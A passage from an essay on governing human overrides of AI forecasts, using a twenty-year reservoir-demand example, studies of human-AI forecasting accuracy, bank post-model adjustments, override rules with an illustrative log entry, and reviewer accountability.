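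It is less clear that adding a person improves an AI system. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But for twenty-year forecasts, an institution doesn't know which of the two is better, so it can't simply choose that one.

How people use the AI may matter a great deal. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 77 people forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some worked without AI, and Ming grouped the others afterwards by how they had used it.

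| Who made the forecasts | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| The market | – | 0.035 |

People who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Ming thinks they used the model to support their first idea instead of challenging it. Engineers who already believe that 6% is too low could do the same, because a language model can easily supply arguments for a higher number. But two of the groups had only nine people each, and Ming didn't assign people to different ways of using the AI, so better forecasters may simply have used it differently. Ming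 is preparing a larger study.

An override is most valuable when the AI is wrong, but people may not be much help then. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) examines data in which an AI gave people advice they couldn't discuss with it, and finds that the human–AI teams gained nothing where the AI made errors.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study mathematically when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI forecast whose quality they don't know. If the person knew exactly how good the AI was, any new information in its forecasts would help. Without that knowledge, the benefit is much easier to guarantee if the person and the AI tend to make opposite errors.

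If they tend to make the same errors, the benefit is guaranteed only when

*shared error* < *AI signal* × *human noise*.

Here, *shared error* is the largest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, *AI signal* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *human noise* is the fraction of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. Suppose a quarter of the variation in the engineers' forecasts is error, and the official is sure the AI signal is at least 0.4. The shared error must then be below 0.1. If only a tenth were error, the limit would fall to 0.04.

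In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. A person reviewing an AI forecast is therefore only a partly independent check on it.

Human input may become more useful as the horizon grows. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products. According to a summary in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), automated forecasts did best at short horizons when demand was very uncertain, while human input helped at longer horizons in stable conditions. This is encouraging for the engineers, but a long horizon in retail is far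 shorter than twenty years, and the next twenty years may not be stable.

Institutions can also combine human and AI forecasts without letting either overrule the other. Chakravorti and colleagues had people and software agents trade in the same markets on whether 30 scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The mixed markets matched or beat software-only ones, except in marketing and education.

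### The case for banning overrides

The best argument for banning overrides is that the people making them are usually worse forecasters than the system they are correcting. The best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on forecasts months ahead, and most engineers and officials aren't superforecasters. Staff also have interests of their own that can bias their overrides, and in the company studies they made many changes with little benefit. A ban would save time and avoid much of this bias.

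But a ban on overrides would also prevent people from stopping an obviously broken forecast. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that listed a textbook for $23 million, and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for a penny each. People can see that such prices are wrong without a forecasting record.

Human control doesn't always make an AI's advice worse. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* describes a field experiment at a European savings bank in which giving a human banker the final say didn't lower the quality of the AI's investment advice.

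A near-ban on overrides makes sense for frequent short-range forecasts from a system with a good record. It is harder to defend for twenty-year forecasts, where neither the AI's advantage over the engineers nor the engineers' own judgment has been tested. I would still put the burden of proof on the person who wants to override, because people adjust sales forecasts too often out of habits that don't depend on the forecast's horizon.

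### How banks adjust their loss forecasts

Banks already use post-model adjustments as a formal way to override models whose forecasts take years to check. These adjustments usually cover a risk that the model misses, and banks often make them when estimating future loan losses.

These adjustments grew during the pandemic because defaults no longer followed the economy in the usual way. Loss models had been fitted to earlier recessions, when borrowers defaulted as output collapsed and people lost their jobs. In 2020 British output fell by about a fifth in a single quarter, but the government paid many workers' wages, lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and defaults stayed low. Some models therefore forecast far too many losses. A model fitted to the low defaults without accounting for the support could forecast too few losses once that support ended.

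Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion to restaurants, and its model forecasts losses of £10 million based on the low defaults of 2020. The managers believe that many restaurants are surviving only because of government support, so they add £15 million to the forecast. They can name what the model is missing and say when they expect to know whether they were right.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to document how they make such adjustments, have independent people review them, and decide when to reduce or remove them. The European Central Bank has discouraged "umbrella" adjustments, which use a single amount to cover a vague collection of risks.

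The bank can use the money it set aside for the restaurant adjustment to cover losses if the restaurants default, or release it if they recover after the support ends. It can also rebuild the model to include government support, which makes a separate adjustment unnecessary. But managers may keep finding new reasons to hold the money. In 2022 several British banks released pandemic adjustments while adding others for the rising cost of living. That was reasonable at the time, but a bank whose adjustments never end probably needs a better model.

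### When nobody can score the override

If the AI puts the chance of a shortage by 2046 at 6% and the engineers put it at 21%, the outcome may not show who was right. No shortage would favour the AI by a factor of only about 1.2, because the AI gave that outcome a 94% chance and the engineers gave it 79%. A shortage would favour the engineers by a factor of 3.5, but even they think it unlikely. And if the engineers' warning leads the region to fix its leaks, the repairs may prevent a shortage and make the engineers' forecast look too pessimistic.

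Neither side can settle the disagreement by demanding proof from the other. If building is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%, both forecasts justify it and the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is 10%, the official has to choose between the forecasts or combine them. An override doesn't have to replace the AI forecast completely; the official could use a simple average of the two, which is 13.5%.

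The official can also test the engineers on shorter forecasts. If the engineers override the same AI system on 40 questions about next year's water use, the official can keep both sets of forecasts and compare their scores to see whether the changes usually help. Good results wouldn't prove much about 2046, but engineers who regularly make one-year forecasts worse would need an unusually strong reason to change a twenty-year one.

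It also helps to separate doubts about the AI system from doubts about the particular forecast. The lack of a long track record is a doubt about the system, and the reliability weight already accounts for it by moving the forecast towards the base rate. Overriding the forecast for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

Discounting the forecast twice could have changed the decision about the town's pipeline, where the AI gave 12%, the base rate was 3% and the threshold for building was 5%. Giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.37 and the base rate the remaining 0.63 produces 6.3%, so the official should build. If an engineer had already lowered the 12% to 6.3% because the system was untested, and the official then applied the same weights, the result would be 4.2% and the town would get no pipeline.

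### Which rules to use

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | People can quickly stop an absurd forecast | They make too many small or hopeful changes |
| Named reasons only | It discourages changes based on a feeling | People are good at finding reasons |
| A limit on size | It limits the harm from a bad override | It blocks the large changes that help most |
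| A second signature | Someone else can notice bias | The second person may sign out of habit |
| An expiry date | Old overrides don't survive by accident | It comes too late once the dam is built |

The best starting point is to require a named reason for each override. An institution could accept three: information the system lacked, an assumption that no longer holds, or a change in the world since the forecast. "It looks too low" would not qualify. This list won't stop people from inventing explanations, though. Fildes and Goodwin watched managers find causes for random sales movements. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for forecast changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

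The engineers can easily test whether missing information matters to a language model's forecast by giving the model the new fact and asking again. If the forecast moves from 6% to 20%, they may not need an override. If it hardly moves, either the first forecast already reflected the fact or the model's estimate of the consequences differs from theirs. They should record every attempt, including any rewording of the question.

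The evidence conflicts on whether to limit the size of changes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept tight limits, but in the company data the largest changes were the most useful. An institution can allow changes beyond a limit but require a second person to approve them. For example, if the AI forecasts 6%, an engineer with a named reason could double or halve the odds alone, which would allow anything from about 3% to 11%. Moving to 21% would need a second signature from someone who has no stake in the reservoir and can provide effective challenge.

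Every override should also expire unless someone renews it. For the reservoir, the expiry date has to fall before the region signs the main construction contract.

### An entry in the override log

The entry below uses invented figures. It would sit alongside the disclosure record for the original forecast.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will average daily demand exceed 100 million litres in any year from 2027 to 2046? |
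| AI forecast | 6% on 1 December 2026 |
| AI forecast after receiving the new information | 9% on 8 December 2026 |
| Engineers' forecast | 21% on 8 December 2026 |
| Reason | Information the system lacked: the region has cancelled its plan to install water meters, so use per person may stop falling |
| Effect on the decision | The region will buy the land now and decide on the dam in 2029 |
| Early indicator | Will use per person be lower in 2028 than in 2026? The AI's view implies an 81% chance and the engineers' view 65% |
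| Review date | 30 June 2029, when the override expires unless someone renews it |
| Names | The engineer who made the change, the person who approved it and the official who used it |

The entry shows that the two forecasts differ only in how likely use per person is to stop falling. Both put the chance of a shortage at 40% if it stops falling and 2% if it keeps falling. The AI system's forecast of 9%, made after it was given the information about the meters, implies about an 18% chance that the fall stops. The engineers think that chance is 50%, so their forecast is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%.

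The indicator figures are based on a 90% chance of lower use in 2028 if the long-term fall continues and a 40% chance if it stops. The engineers should reduce their forecast from 21% to about 14% if use is lower in 2028, and raise it to about 35% if it isn't. Writing down these revisions in 2026 makes it harder for them to explain away the result in 2029.

One indicator won't settle the matter. Lower use would favour the AI's view by a factor of only 1.25, and higher or unchanged use would favour the engineers' by about 1.8. The official should look for two or three more indicators, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same summer's rainfall.

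### Who is accountable

A log also helps establish who is responsible for a forecast that nobody changed. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) argues that AI can influence a central bank's decision long before anyone votes on interest rates, by shaping which risks and trends policymakers consider. The committee remains formally responsible, but it may be hard to find out whose judgment the decision rested on.

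Mustacchi considers human oversight meaningful only if people can understand, question and reject the system's output. The institution should be able to reconstruct what the AI contributed, who reviewed it, what limits they found, whether they overrode it and who took responsibility for using it.

Approval can easily become a habit. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change fewer forecasts as the meeting goes on and they get tired. If an office approves 200 AI forecasts in a row, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading them. A manager could check whether they are by occasionally inserting a forecast with an obvious fault, such as demand in gallons instead of litres, and removing it before it reaches a minister.

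An institution that records only overrides gives its staff a reason to avoid them. An engineer whose override turns out to be wrong is on record as having made the mistake, but anyone who accepts a wrong forecast can blame the developer. The person who accepts a forecast should therefore sign for that decision too, and write a sentence on what they checked.

Reviewers would be more independent if they wrote down their own forecast before seeing the AI's. In the 2016 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts first ended up about 8 percentiles away from them on average, compared with about 19 for people who didn't see them. Seeing the forecasts first made people more accurate because the model was good. When nobody knows how good the AI is, an independent second opinion is more useful. People who checked their own guesses in Ming's pilot did poorly, which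 suggests having someone else compare the two forecasts.

### Keeping people in practice

Harford argues that forecasts are often valuable because of what people learn by making them. He compares using an AI forecast to having a language model write your essay. The result may be excellent, but you have missed thinking it through. A good planning exercise also brings experts and decision-makers together. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes showing that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation among participants, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind.

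If the region's engineers stopped forecasting demand, few of them would know after ten years which assumptions matter most, and the official would have nobody qualified to override the AI. The region would also stop recording the errors in human forecasts, which can help it judge how wide the range in a twenty-year forecast should be.

There is little sign so far that AI has made expert human forecasters less independent. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear evidence that people's forecasts had moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

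Software can make people do more of the thinking, though they may not like it. Ming also tested a model set up to respond with questions instead of answers. Of its users, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer did about as well at forecasting as people without AI. Users rated the experience only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

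A less time-consuming option is to have the engineers forecast perhaps twenty questions a year before they see the AI's forecasts. Most of the questions should resolve within a year, so that the engineers learn from their mistakes, and a few should run to 2046. This would take each engineer a few days a year.
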